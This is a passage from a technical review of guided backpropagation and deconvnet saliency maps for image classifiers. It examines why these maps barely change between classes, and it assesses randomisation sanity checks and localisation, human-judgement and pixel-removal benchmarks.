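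Trained weights satisfy neither condition. First-layer filters tend to respond most strongly to edges, and they need not be orthogonal or equally long. But a weaker result holds for any weights if the units have no bias terms. At each ReLU layer, guided backpropagation sets the negative backward signals to zero. The dot product of the backward signal with the activations multiplies each of those negative signals by an activation of zero or more, so removing them can only raise the dot product or leave it the same. Passing the signal back through the linear layer below then leaves the dot product unchanged.

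In the two-pixel network from the first section, the image was (2, 1). Its dot product with the plain gradient (3, −2) is 4, which equals the class score. Its dot product with the guided map (3, 0) is 6, because the map leaves out the deleted unit's contribution of −2.

Guided backpropagation increases the dot product between the backward signal and the activations at every layer, whatever the trained weights are. This doesn't guarantee a smaller angle between them, because the signal may also grow in other directions. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the two align in a trained network.

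### How alignment builds up in a deep network

In a deep network, alignment in the upper layers carries over to the signals below, which is why Zheng and colleagues reject the independence that Nie and colleagues assumed. One can calculate how much difference this makes in a random network of wide dense layers with equal numbers of units. Let a be the cosine between the signal and the activations after one backward ReLU and mask, and let β = arctan a. After the next backward ReLU and mask, the cosine is

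(a/2 + aβ/π + 1/π) / √((1 + a²)(1/2 + β/π) + a/π).

Starting from a class's random weights (a = 0), the cosine takes the values 0.45, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.72 over successive layers. If the signals were independent at every layer, it would stay at 0.45. Depth therefore strengthens alignment in the first few layers and has little further effect, at least with random weights and layers of equal width.

Alignment alone can't explain class insensitivity. If the "cat" and "dog" signals each had a cosine of 0.72 with the activations and were otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them would be 0.72², or 0.52. For two maps to have a cosine of 0.99 with each other through alignment alone, each would need a cosine of 0.995 with the photograph. Guided maps of trained networks leave out flat areas and much of the background, so they can't be that close to the photograph. Most of their similarity must come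 from something else they share, such as the same active filters combined in nearly the same amounts.

The signals for two classes also converge in deconvnet without pooling, which has no information about the image. Alignment with the image therefore can't explain that convergence.

### Replacing, removing and ranking units

In one experiment testing their account, Zheng and colleagues drew VGG-16's weights from Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions. If alignment depends on the directions of the weight vectors, it shouldn't require Gaussian weights. Uniform weights are a slightly harder case because they aren't exactly isotropic. For an input of (1, 0.5) and weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the active filters average to a vector in the direction (1, 0.36), so the smaller pixel comes out too weak. With dozens of inputs of similar size, the distortion nearly disappears.

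A more revealing experiment compared two ways of destroying what a layer has learned. Replacing the layer's weights with random ones often leaves the guided backpropagation map largely unchanged, but removing weights changes it.

The eight filters from the section on random networks show why. They were 45 degrees apart, the input pointed at 10 degrees, and an equal sum of the four active filters pointed at 22.5 degrees. Rotating all eight filters by 20 degrees, as a stand-in for randomising them, activates a different set of four. Their sum points at −2.5 degrees, which is exactly as close to the input as before. If the active filters at 45 and 90 degrees are instead removed from the original set, the remaining two active filters add up to a vector at −22.5 degrees, much further from the input. Random replacements still cover all directions, so the mask can select filters that suit the input,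 but removing filters leaves some directions uncovered.

A map can therefore change little when a layer's weights are randomised and still depend on that layer, because the signal must pass through some set of filters, though many different sets will do. A map that passes through a randomisation test largely unchanged doesn't depend on what the layer learned, but it may well depend on the layer having enough varied units.

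The theory also implies that strongly active units matter most, so Zheng and colleagues compared large activations with small ones. Each unit contributes its signal times its activation to the dot product with the input. In a random layer whose signals are unrelated to the activations, the more active half of the active units supplies about 80% of the total. If the signals have become proportional to the activations, that share rises to about 93%. Binder and colleagues also use large activations to explain why maps survive randomisation.

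### Masks and switches as the cause

Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, attribute the upper layers' loss of influence to the information that the backward pass takes from the forward pass. They applied LRP, mainly with the z⁺ rule, to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and one for a mixture of ten classes picked at random from the top 100, and all four maps were almost identical.

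Gu and colleagues trace how relevance passes down through the network. In the dense layers, only active units can receive relevance. At a pooling layer, only the position with the largest value in the forward pass can. The convolutional layers then spread the relevance over the pixels that these units cover. None of these restrictions depends on the class, so the same units receive relevance for "zebra" as for "elephant", and the maps highlight the same pixels. They apply the same explanation to deconvnet, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

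Gu and colleagues also found that eight active units in VGG-16's first dense layer had nearly identical LRP maps for one photograph of a toyshop. Nie and colleagues had inferred the same for guided backpropagation from two histograms of weights. Gu and colleagues compared the maps directly, although their sample was small and LRP uses a different backward rule from guided backpropagation. The units weren't interchangeable, since subtracting a contrasting map from each unit's map left different units' maps highlighting a lion, a gorilla and a monkey among the toys.

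The weak step in the argument is inferring that the maps look the same because the same units receive a signal. The signals (9, 1) and (1, 9) reach the same two units, but their cosine similarity is only 0.22. Something else must make the amounts similar. For guided backpropagation, even the set of units could differ, since the backward ReLU removes signals that are negative for the chosen class.

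Sixt and colleagues reject the diagnosis in a single sentence, and their theorem supports them for the z⁺ rule. The signals converge because the matrices have no negative entries. LRP's z rule has the same masks and switches and doesn't converge. The masks help determine the direction that the signals converge to, because they enter the matrices through inactive units, which have x = 0 and receive nothing.

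The theorem can't settle which explanation is right for guided backpropagation and deconvnet, but two comparisons show that the backward ReLU makes the difference. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation use the same masks and switches, but Nie and colleagues found that only the gradient's values changed greatly with the class. Shared masks and switches are therefore not enough to make the signals merge. Deconvnet without pooling uses neither, yet its signals for different classes still draw together in a deep random network, so masks and switches aren't necessary either.

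Masks and switches do matter, and the denial goes too far if it is read as saying they don't. They determine which picture the merged signal produces, and they probably explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi found even the plain gradient insensitive. Gu and colleagues' diagnosis correctly explains where a map can be bright but doesn't fully explain why two classes give the same brightness there.

On present evidence, the most plausible account combines parts of all three explanations. The backward ReLU makes the signals for different classes converge, as non-negative matrices do in LRP. In guided backpropagation, the forward mask also makes the common signal more like the activations. The masks, switches and trained filters then turn that signal into a particular image. How much each of these contributes in a trained network remains uncertain. One could measure this by recording, at every layer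 of VGG-16, the cosine between two classes' signals and the cosine of each signal with the activations. If the two signals converge well before either resembles the activations, rectification contributes the most.

### Whether "information used" explains a decision

Zheng and colleagues interpret aligned maps as showing the information that the model used. On their account, each layer discards some of the input, and the map shows what remains. To test this, they feed the maps back into the model and see how it responds.

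If the classifier still recognises a cat from the guided map alone, the map has kept enough of the photograph for that decision. This tells us something about the convolutional filters, but it is a weak test of an explanation, because an unaltered copy of the photograph would also pass. A good score supports the map as an explanation only if the map has left things out and what it left out doesn't affect the class score. A poor score would also be ambiguous, because the classifier learned from photographs and may fail on a grey picture of outlines even when the outlines contain everything it normally relies on.

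A network can also use information without counting it in favour of a class, as with the dog behind the fence. To explain the answer "dog", a map would have to show whether the fence counted for or against it. It would also have to differ from the map for another class wherever the evidence differed, and guided backpropagation maps do neither.

*CASE* argues that any map offered as an explanation of one class loses value if the maps for other classes are nearly identical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a map largely insensitive to the network's parameters can't by itself support strong claims about how that particular model reasons. The "information used" reading can survive both objections if it claims only that the map describes what the network's filters passed on from this photograph, and leaves open what the classifier then did with it.

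## Tests that randomise the network's weights or labels

If a guided backpropagation map shows only what the filters passed on, destroying the layers that turn filter outputs into class scores should barely alter it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, Adebayo and colleagues damaged a network, recomputed the maps for the same images and measured how much the maps had changed. They changed the network and not the target class, so their results are about model insensitivity. But the first step of their main test replaces the weights that separate one class from another, so it is also evidence about class insensitivity.

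### Damaging the weights and the labels

In cascading randomisation, the experimenter replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and computes the map, then randomises the next layer down as well and recomputes the map, and continues until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this on Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, re-initialising one block of layers at each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer or block at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

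Their third test randomises the labels instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels. For this test they used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing. They also ran the weight tests on these networks.

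"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations, one on the signed values and one on their absolute values. The third was SSIM, and the fourth was a correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of an image.

The plain gradient's maps changed when the weights did. They reported that guided maps "show no change regardless of model degradation" on every network and dataset. Randomising any single layer also left the guided maps almost unchanged. They also tested an Inception v4 that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

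The evidence from shuffled labels was weaker. The guided maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could take them for a reasonable explanation. It is questionable whether this counts as a failure, because an MNIST picture contains nothing except the digit, and a network that memorises digits has to use them as much as one that recognises them.

The evidence that deconvnet also fails comes from a later rerun by Sixt and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvnet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits them with this result.

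### What the last layer shows about the class

Randomising the last layer is much like changing the target class, because both change only the values that start the backward pass. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect how the last layer separates cats from dogs, since randomising replaced the weights that did so.

This test compares a class with a random logit, not with another class. But if the maps for two classes are both close to the map for the same random logit, they must also be close to each other. For example, if the "cat" and "dog" maps each have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the random logit's map, each is about 8 degrees from it. The two class maps are then at most about 16 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.96.

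An unchanged map after randomising the early layers would support the much stronger conclusion that the map does not depend on anything the network has learned. Those layers contain the filters that detect edges and textures, and changing them also changes the masks and switches above. The most surprising finding in the 2018 result was that maps did stay unchanged under this test, but that finding was wrong.

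### The bug and the rerun

There was reason to doubt it from the start, because guided backpropagation builds its map by adding up first-layer filters at different positions. New filters therefore have to give a different sum, even if both maps resemble the photograph. In the same year, Nie and colleagues' partly trained VGG-16 had also produced guided maps that changed as its convolutional layers received their trained weights.

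In a footnote, Sixt and colleagues report that their guided maps differed from the published ones and that they had confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug kept the maps identical even when early layers were randomised, and it also affected Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a Grad-CAM map. They don't describe the bug or say whether it affected the small networks and the X-ray example. Because the X-ray comparison involves a network whose early layers are also random, it is safest to disregard that comparison until someone repeats it.

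They reran the cascading test on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet images, using SSIM to compare each map with the original. Randomising the last layer still left the guided backpropagation maps identical. SSIM stayed close to 1 for a group of methods, including guided backpropagation and deconvnet, even after the cascade reached the convolutional layers. The plain gradient was among the methods whose maps changed. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

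The correction therefore removes the claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the network at all. The finding about the upper layers, the only one that matters for class insensitivity, still holds and now covers deconvnet too.

Other methods looked insensitive in the 2018 tests because they multiply the gradient by the image. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascade on an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Leaving it out nearly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, because the photograph's outlines had supplied much of the similarity. Guided backpropagation never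 multiplies by the photograph, so its insensitivity must come from the backward rule.

Adebayo and colleagues offered an explanation based on a tiny network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a flat area, the units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, only some are active, so the edge shows up in the map. This explains well how masks can draw edges without training, but it can't explain why guided backpropagation failed the test and the plain gradient passed. Every backward signal in this network is 1, so the backward ReLU deletes nothing and the two methods give exactly the same map.

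### When a random network highlights the right object

Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests but object to the choice of images. ImageNet photographs, like MNIST digits, usually show a single centred object. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, because the picture contains little else. If the maps of a trained and an untrained network both outline a bird, the method may have described both correctly.

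They use causal inference to argue that the task confounds the comparison between trained and random networks, because it determines both which images the experimenter uses and what the trained network learns. To correct for this, they average the difference between the two networks' maps over several tasks, including artificial ones where the networks should respond to different things.

In one such task, they deleted half of the digit from half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the intact ones. For an intact digit, this network's guided map differed clearly from a random network's.

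For another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name what had been added, both to 99% accuracy. For the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a second group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the object from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, the fine-tuned network's guided backpropagation map covered only the espresso. The maps from a ResNet-18 with random weights and from one with only its original ImageNet training covered both objects.

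The plain gradient did equally well on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and printed a few examples, but the differences they describe are large.

These results are compatible with class insensitivity because each comparison is between maps from two networks, not between maps for different targets in the same network. In the paired photographs, an object from the second group never affected the correct label, so fine-tuning could have led the convolutional layers to stop responding to baboons. If so, the forward masks would block most signals to the baboon's half of the picture for every target, and the guided map for "banana" would show the espresso too.

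Two further experiments on the fine-tuned network would check this. The first is to randomise only its last layer. If the convolutional layers select what the guided map shows, the map should still highlight the espresso. The second is to put an espresso next to a banana, both from the first group, and compute a map for each class. If guided backpropagation is class-insensitive here too, both maps should show both objects.

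Yona and Greenfeld do refute the broad claim that guided maps are independent of the model and therefore useless for debugging it. The clearest case is the digit-and-shape task, where the image and the kind of network stay the same but the guided map still shows which object each network learned to use. A developer could learn from such a map, provided the network discards the irrelevant object before the dense layers.

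Their revised test is easy to pass, because one task with a clear difference is normally enough to make the average non-zero. They concede that it may be too weak for choosing between methods. Their objection also doesn't explain why, on the original ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient's map changed and guided backpropagation's did not. If a random network's map rightly highlights the bird, the plain gradient's map should have stayed on the bird too.

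### Noise passes the test

The plain gradient passed these tests partly because of noise. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated their similarity measures by comparing gradient maps for 50 images with random noise. The average SSIM was 0.00027, and the Spearman correlation was also practically zero. High scores are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but a method that drew fresh noise each time would pass the tests perfectly.

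Binder and colleagues developed this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They have similar results to the SSIM one discussed earlier for Spearman correlation and mean squared error. Before computing the mean squared error, they divided each map by its root mean square, so that identical maps have an error of 0 and unrelated maps centred on zero have an error of 2. The plain gradient scored close to 2 after randomisation, about the same as pure noise.

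The same pair of maps can also pass or fail the test depending on whether their absolute or signed values are compared. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in integrated gradients maps after randomising several blocks. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the randomisation test because it disagreed with another test. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with a blurred copy and measured how far the class score fell. Regions chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the score more than those chosen by the plain gradient or integrated gradients, even though guided backpropagation did worse on the randomisation test. A method can do well on the blurring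 test without being sensitive to the class, because any method that finds the main object will tend to choose regions that lower the score. But the disagreement suggests that the randomisation test doesn't rank methods by their general usefulness.

### What survives below the random layers

Cascading randomisation has another limitation, which comes from the network rather than the measurement. Until the cascade reaches the lower layers, they process the photograph exactly as before. If they don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether trained or random. An accurate map should leave that patch blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised, and this alone makes the two maps somewhat similar.

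Binder and colleagues also argue that strongly active units tend to keep their influence. Take a unit in the first random layer, with Gaussian weights on its inputs. Let n_L of the inputs be large and n_S small, with every large input at least K times any small one. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small inputs contribute more is at most

1/2 − arctan(K√(n_L/n_S))/π.

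With 100 large inputs, 900 small ones and K = 10, this is about 9%. The probability that the small inputs' total is larger in absolute value than the large inputs' total, whatever their signs, is at most twice that. Units that responded strongly to the bird will therefore usually dominate the output of a random layer, as they may have in the trained layer.

The argument extends from activations to maps only if the method gives more credit to inputs that contribute more. Binder and colleagues prove this for LRP, Shapley values and the gradient multiplied by the input, but not for guided backpropagation, whose backward step never multiplies by an activation. For guided backpropagation, this property can follow from the alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe, since an aligned signal is larger where the activations are large. They too conclude that randomising the upper layers leaves the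 alignment intact.

When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with their original values because a skip connection carried the signal around that layer. The network's behaviour had changed only partly, so a faithful map should have stayed largely the same.

These arguments justify some similarity between the maps, but not nearly identical maps when the last layer is random. No skip connection bypasses that layer, and its random weights give class scores unrelated to the old ones. Suppose a dog and a fence both activate the lower layers strongly. An accurate map may well show both before and after the last layer is randomised, but the balance between them should shift because the weights that determine how each affects the "dog" score are now random. In guided maps, that balance hardly changes.

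Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Used this way, the test still counts against guided backpropagation at the last layer. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features that survive top-down randomisation.

### Later versions of the tests

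Hedström et al. proposed two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison. The other checks whether a map becomes more complex once all the weights are random, instead of using similarity measures.

The second repair deals with the problems of SSIM but is poorly suited to detecting class insensitivity. It compares a trained network with a completely random one, so it can't isolate the last layer. Guided backpropagation maps from an untrained VGG-16 keep fine background detail that the trained filters remove, and this could easily count as a rise in complexity. Guided backpropagation might then pass the test even if its maps ignored the target class.

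*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the original tests to networks that locate and classify objects. It found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the explanation method. On a checklist of visible changes, where higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights, guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN.

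The high score doesn't count in favour of guided backpropagation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the guided rule changes nothing and the method behaves like the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern appeared in the maps as the weights became random, and it kept SSIM high even as it shifted across the image. The result for SSD is unclear because Padmanabhan and colleagues first report that every method passed the weight test, but later call SSD's explanations insensitive to randomised weights. They used only 15 images for this test.

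Their label test gave a clearer result. They trained two versions of SSD to find marine debris, one with correct labels and one with random labels and distorted boxes. The guided maps of the two versions differed in strength and texture, and for some objects they highlighted different features. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that guided maps can reflect what a network has learned.

Researchers were still using the weight test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes it as a complementary check, citing criticisms by Binder and colleagues. Its experiment randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16, the dense ones, so it is closer to a test of class sensitivity than a full cascade would be. SplitLRP's maps from before and after randomisation had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. A noisy method can score well on this test by accident, but a correlation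 that high is strong evidence that SplitLRP's maps barely depend on the weights in those layers.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the backward calculations instead of the finished maps. It treats the backward pass as a set of weighted routes from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between two such sets. Under cascading randomisation, this distance separated trained networks from random ones even where their maps looked alike. The framework covers the plain gradient and the αβ family of LRP rules, but the distinction between the calculation and the map also applies to guided backpropagation. Randomising the dense layers changes the numbers that guided backpropagation sends through them, but most of that change disappears before the signal reaches the pixels, so little of it shows in the map.

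## Tests against known object locations, pixel removal and human judgement

The randomisation tests compare a method's maps with each other. Other tests compare the maps with something outside the method, such as the true outline of an object, the fall in a class score after removing pixels, or people's guesses about which class a map explains. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation do well on some of these tests and badly on others. A class-insensitive map can do very well if each picture contains only one object of interest.

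### Outlining the foreground

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested all three methods on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with a correct outline of the foreground object. They ran the backward pass from the highest logit and gave the resulting map to GrabCut, a standard program for separating an object from its background. They then measured the overlap between GrabCut's outline and the correct one as the area inside both divided by the area inside either.

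| Method | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07% | 56.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 56.25% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 48.16% |

For comparison, they also gave GrabCut the same fixed blob for every photograph, which scored 46.27% without using a network. Deconvnet scored only slightly higher than the blob on overlap, and lower on the share of pixels labelled correctly. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation came close to the 57.3% scored by an earlier system trained on outlines and bounding boxes.

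A map can achieve these good segmentation results without any information about the class. Only 215 of the benchmark's 445 object categories were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. For the other 230, no logit matched the category exactly, so the backward pass had to start from some other class. The overall scores suggest that the maps often led GrabCut to the right object anyway. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the networks had learned what objects look like in general. Their experiments with swapped neurons imply that a random logit would have given much the same outlines.

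The test is also a poor measure of sharpness. Guided backpropagation's maps were much crisper than the plain gradient's but scored no better, apparently because GrabCut works best with a diffuse map. Maps that concentrated on an object's boundary could leave holes in the middle.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes that each contain 3 to 10 simple solids. A network answers questions about the solids, such as what a particular sphere is made of. Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about exactly one object, and the software that drew the scene records which pixels belong to that object.

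Arras and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls on the correct object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The average object covers 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, so a map with the same value at every pixel would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

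| Method | Mass, correct object | Rank, correct object | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Guided backpropagation placed 58% of its total on the correct object and 72% on objects of any kind. So roughly four-fifths of the amount on objects was on the correct one, even though that object covered on average only a sixth of the objects' combined area. The method succeeded on this test, and Arras and colleagues present the result as evidence against the claim by Sixt and colleagues that such maps can't explain a prediction faithfully.

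But the benchmark varies the question rather than the target. The network's convolutional layers process the scene, and its dense layers then combine pairs of positions in the last feature map with an encoding of the question. A new question therefore changes the forward masks in the dense layers, and these masks can block the signal to every object except one. In an ordinary classifier, the masks stay the same when the class being explained changes from "cat" to "dog" for the same image.

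The backward pass always started from the answer the network had given. A test for class insensitivity would keep the question "What colour is the small sphere?" and compare the maps for "red" and "blue". If the two maps were identical, guided backpropagation would score the same on an answer the network had not given as on the one it had.

Arras and colleagues find it unsurprising that an ordinary classifier's maps look alike for different classes, because the classifier detects the same features whatever the class and combines them into class scores only at the end. They suggest that separating classes may be a slightly overstated goal for networks trained on single-object photographs. Their description of the features is fair, but the weights that combine those features differ between classes, and an explanation of one class's score should reflect those weights.

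### Which ReLUs to modify

Arras and colleagues tried each modified rule on every ReLU and on only those in the convolutional layers, and reported the better version. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when they modified every ReLU. Deconvnet scored close to zero when they modified every ReLU, and about 0.15 higher when they modified only the convolutional ones.

The network's design can explain deconvnet's collapse. The network has no max-pooling, so it lacks the switches that give deconvnet information about the image. If every ReLU follows the deconvnet rule, the backward pass depends on the scene and the question only through the choice of answer. The dense layers also apply the same weights to every pair of positions, so without masks from the forward pass, each position in the last feature map receives the same signal. The final map is then identical for every scene with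 the same answer, and nearly uniform across the image.

When deconvnet is applied only to the convolutional layers, the dense layers still use the ordinary gradient. The masks in the dense layers then determine which positions receive a strong signal, and deconvnet only carries that signal down to the pixels. Deconvnet's score of 0.18 comes from a network without the pooling switches the method depends on, so the score is weak evidence about deconvnet on VGG-16, which has five pooling layers.

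### Asking people which class a map explains

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tested class insensitivity directly. They chose PASCAL VOC photographs containing objects from exactly two categories and made maps with VGG-16 and AlexNet. They asked 43 online workers which of the two categories each map depicted, so guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 90 combinations of image and category, and each map received nine ratings.

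| Method | Correct answers alone | Combined with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 53.33% | 61.23% |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |

(The identical figures in the last column may be a slip, because the paper also states that the combination with guided backpropagation did best.)

Guided backpropagation scored below chance, but its maps did not necessarily mislead people. Each percentage comes from 810 ratings, which would give a standard error of about 1.8 points if they were all independent. But nine people rated each map, and people looking at the same map tend to agree. If they always agreed, there would be only 90 independent results and the standard error would be 5.3 points. On that cautious estimate, neither method used alone differs clearly from guessing. Selvaraju and colleagues also suggest that deconvnet separates classes better than guided backpropagation. The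 nine-point gap is only weak evidence for this, although it agrees with the slightly larger distances Nie and colleagues measured between deconvnet maps.

If people see a map for each of the two classes, class-insensitive maps should produce a score near 50%. For example, if the "dog" and "sofa" maps of a photograph are identical and everyone answers "dog", they will be right about one map and wrong about the other. If people see a map for only one class per photograph, the score could be anything, because it would depend on how often the experimenters picked the more prominent object. The paper appears to describe maps for both classes, but Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a shorter report of the same study also titled *Grad-CAM*, describe a map for one of them. How to interpret the 44.44% depends on which description is correct.

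In a second experiment, 54 workers saw maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet for photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and judged which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the more accurate network, the average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. So people could learn something about the networks from guided backpropagation maps, even though they couldn't tell which class a map was for. But the experiment compared only one pair of networks, and VGG-16's smaller filters and strides may produce more attractive maps for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

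Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering parts of the image, which depends on the class. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.254 for Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation did worse, but neither method agreed closely with the effect of covering.

People have trouble with other kinds of map too. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw four maps, each for a different class, and did not do very well at picking the one for the correct class. The study also found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and how confident people were in the network's prediction, so good localisation scores can't replace a test of whether people can use the maps.

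### Covering the highest-scoring regions

In a pixel-removal test, the experimenter removes the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. This doesn't require known object locations. Samek and colleagues divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, 15.7% of the image, with random colours one after another. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared the results with replacing squares in random order.

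Deconvnet clearly beat the random order on all three collections, though LRP did better. The plain gradient did worse than deconvnet and, on one collection, worse than the random order. The comparison did not include guided backpropagation.

Deconvnet can do well on pixel removal tests without its maps depending on the class, because the edge responses in the early layers feed into the features of almost every class. Replacing an outline with coloured noise destroys features that many classes share and adds false edges. The score for "dog" will probably fall, but so might the score for any other class that had some support in the picture.

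A photograph with three regions, a dog, a sofa and a bare wall, shows how the choice of class affects the test. Suppose that removing the dog lowers the "dog" score by 6 and the "sofa" score by 1, removing the sofa does the reverse, and removing the wall does nothing. A class-insensitive method ranks the dog first for both classes. After removing one region, the scores fall as follows:

| Region removed first | Fall in "dog" | Fall in "sofa" | Average |
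|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| The dog, for both classes | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Each class's own object | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Samek and colleagues explained only the class the network had predicted. If that class is "dog", the class-insensitive method scores 6, the same as a perfect method. Its failure shows up only when the experimenter also explains "sofa", and even then it scores well above the random order on average.

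### Removing pixels and training again

Covering part of an image also produces a picture unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by training new networks on the altered images, a test they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. Removing the top pixels of a good ranking should remove information the network needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

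When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than missing information.

On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level of removal. It also did no better than a Sobel filter, an edge detector that doesn't use the network. The plain gradient and integrated gradients failed in the same way, and all three methods had similar accuracies. The test therefore can't distinguish a class-insensitive method from one whose maps vary greatly with the class.

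The poor scores are probably due largely to the shape of the regions removed. On the half-dark, half-bright grey strip from the earlier sections, the guided map from two edge filters marked only the two pixels beside the boundary. Replacing the highest-ranked pixel with the average, 0.5, leaves 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 around the boundary, so a retrained network can still find the edge, as it can when both marked pixels are replaced. The removed pixels may even help the network, since they can trace the object's outline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of missing pixels as a cue.

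Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how much the shape of the removed region affects accuracy after retraining. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed half of each image either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, although neither choice used the network. They then blurred maps from several methods, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM but not deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it uses only the map and so can't add information about the network.

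*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. With guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Methods with smooth maps did best, and the paper's own method matched them when its maps were smoothed.

Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the maps' values before ranking them raised guided backpropagation slightly above random removal. Squaring moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so part of the original failure probably came from leaving those pixels in place. Averaging squared maps over noisy copies of the image helped far more, and on the bird photographs the best results came from guided backpropagation treated this way or in a closely related way. The worse-than-random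 result therefore applies to one way of ranking pixels. It doesn't contradict guided backpropagation's good scores on CLEVR-XAI, because thin outlines can lie on the right object and still be a poor choice of pixels to erase.

### Several classes in one picture

A localisation test can expose class insensitivity if each picture contains several classes and the experimenter explains each one. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes one such test, the grid pointing game, which joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. A method's score for a class is the share of the map's positive values that falls on that class's photograph.

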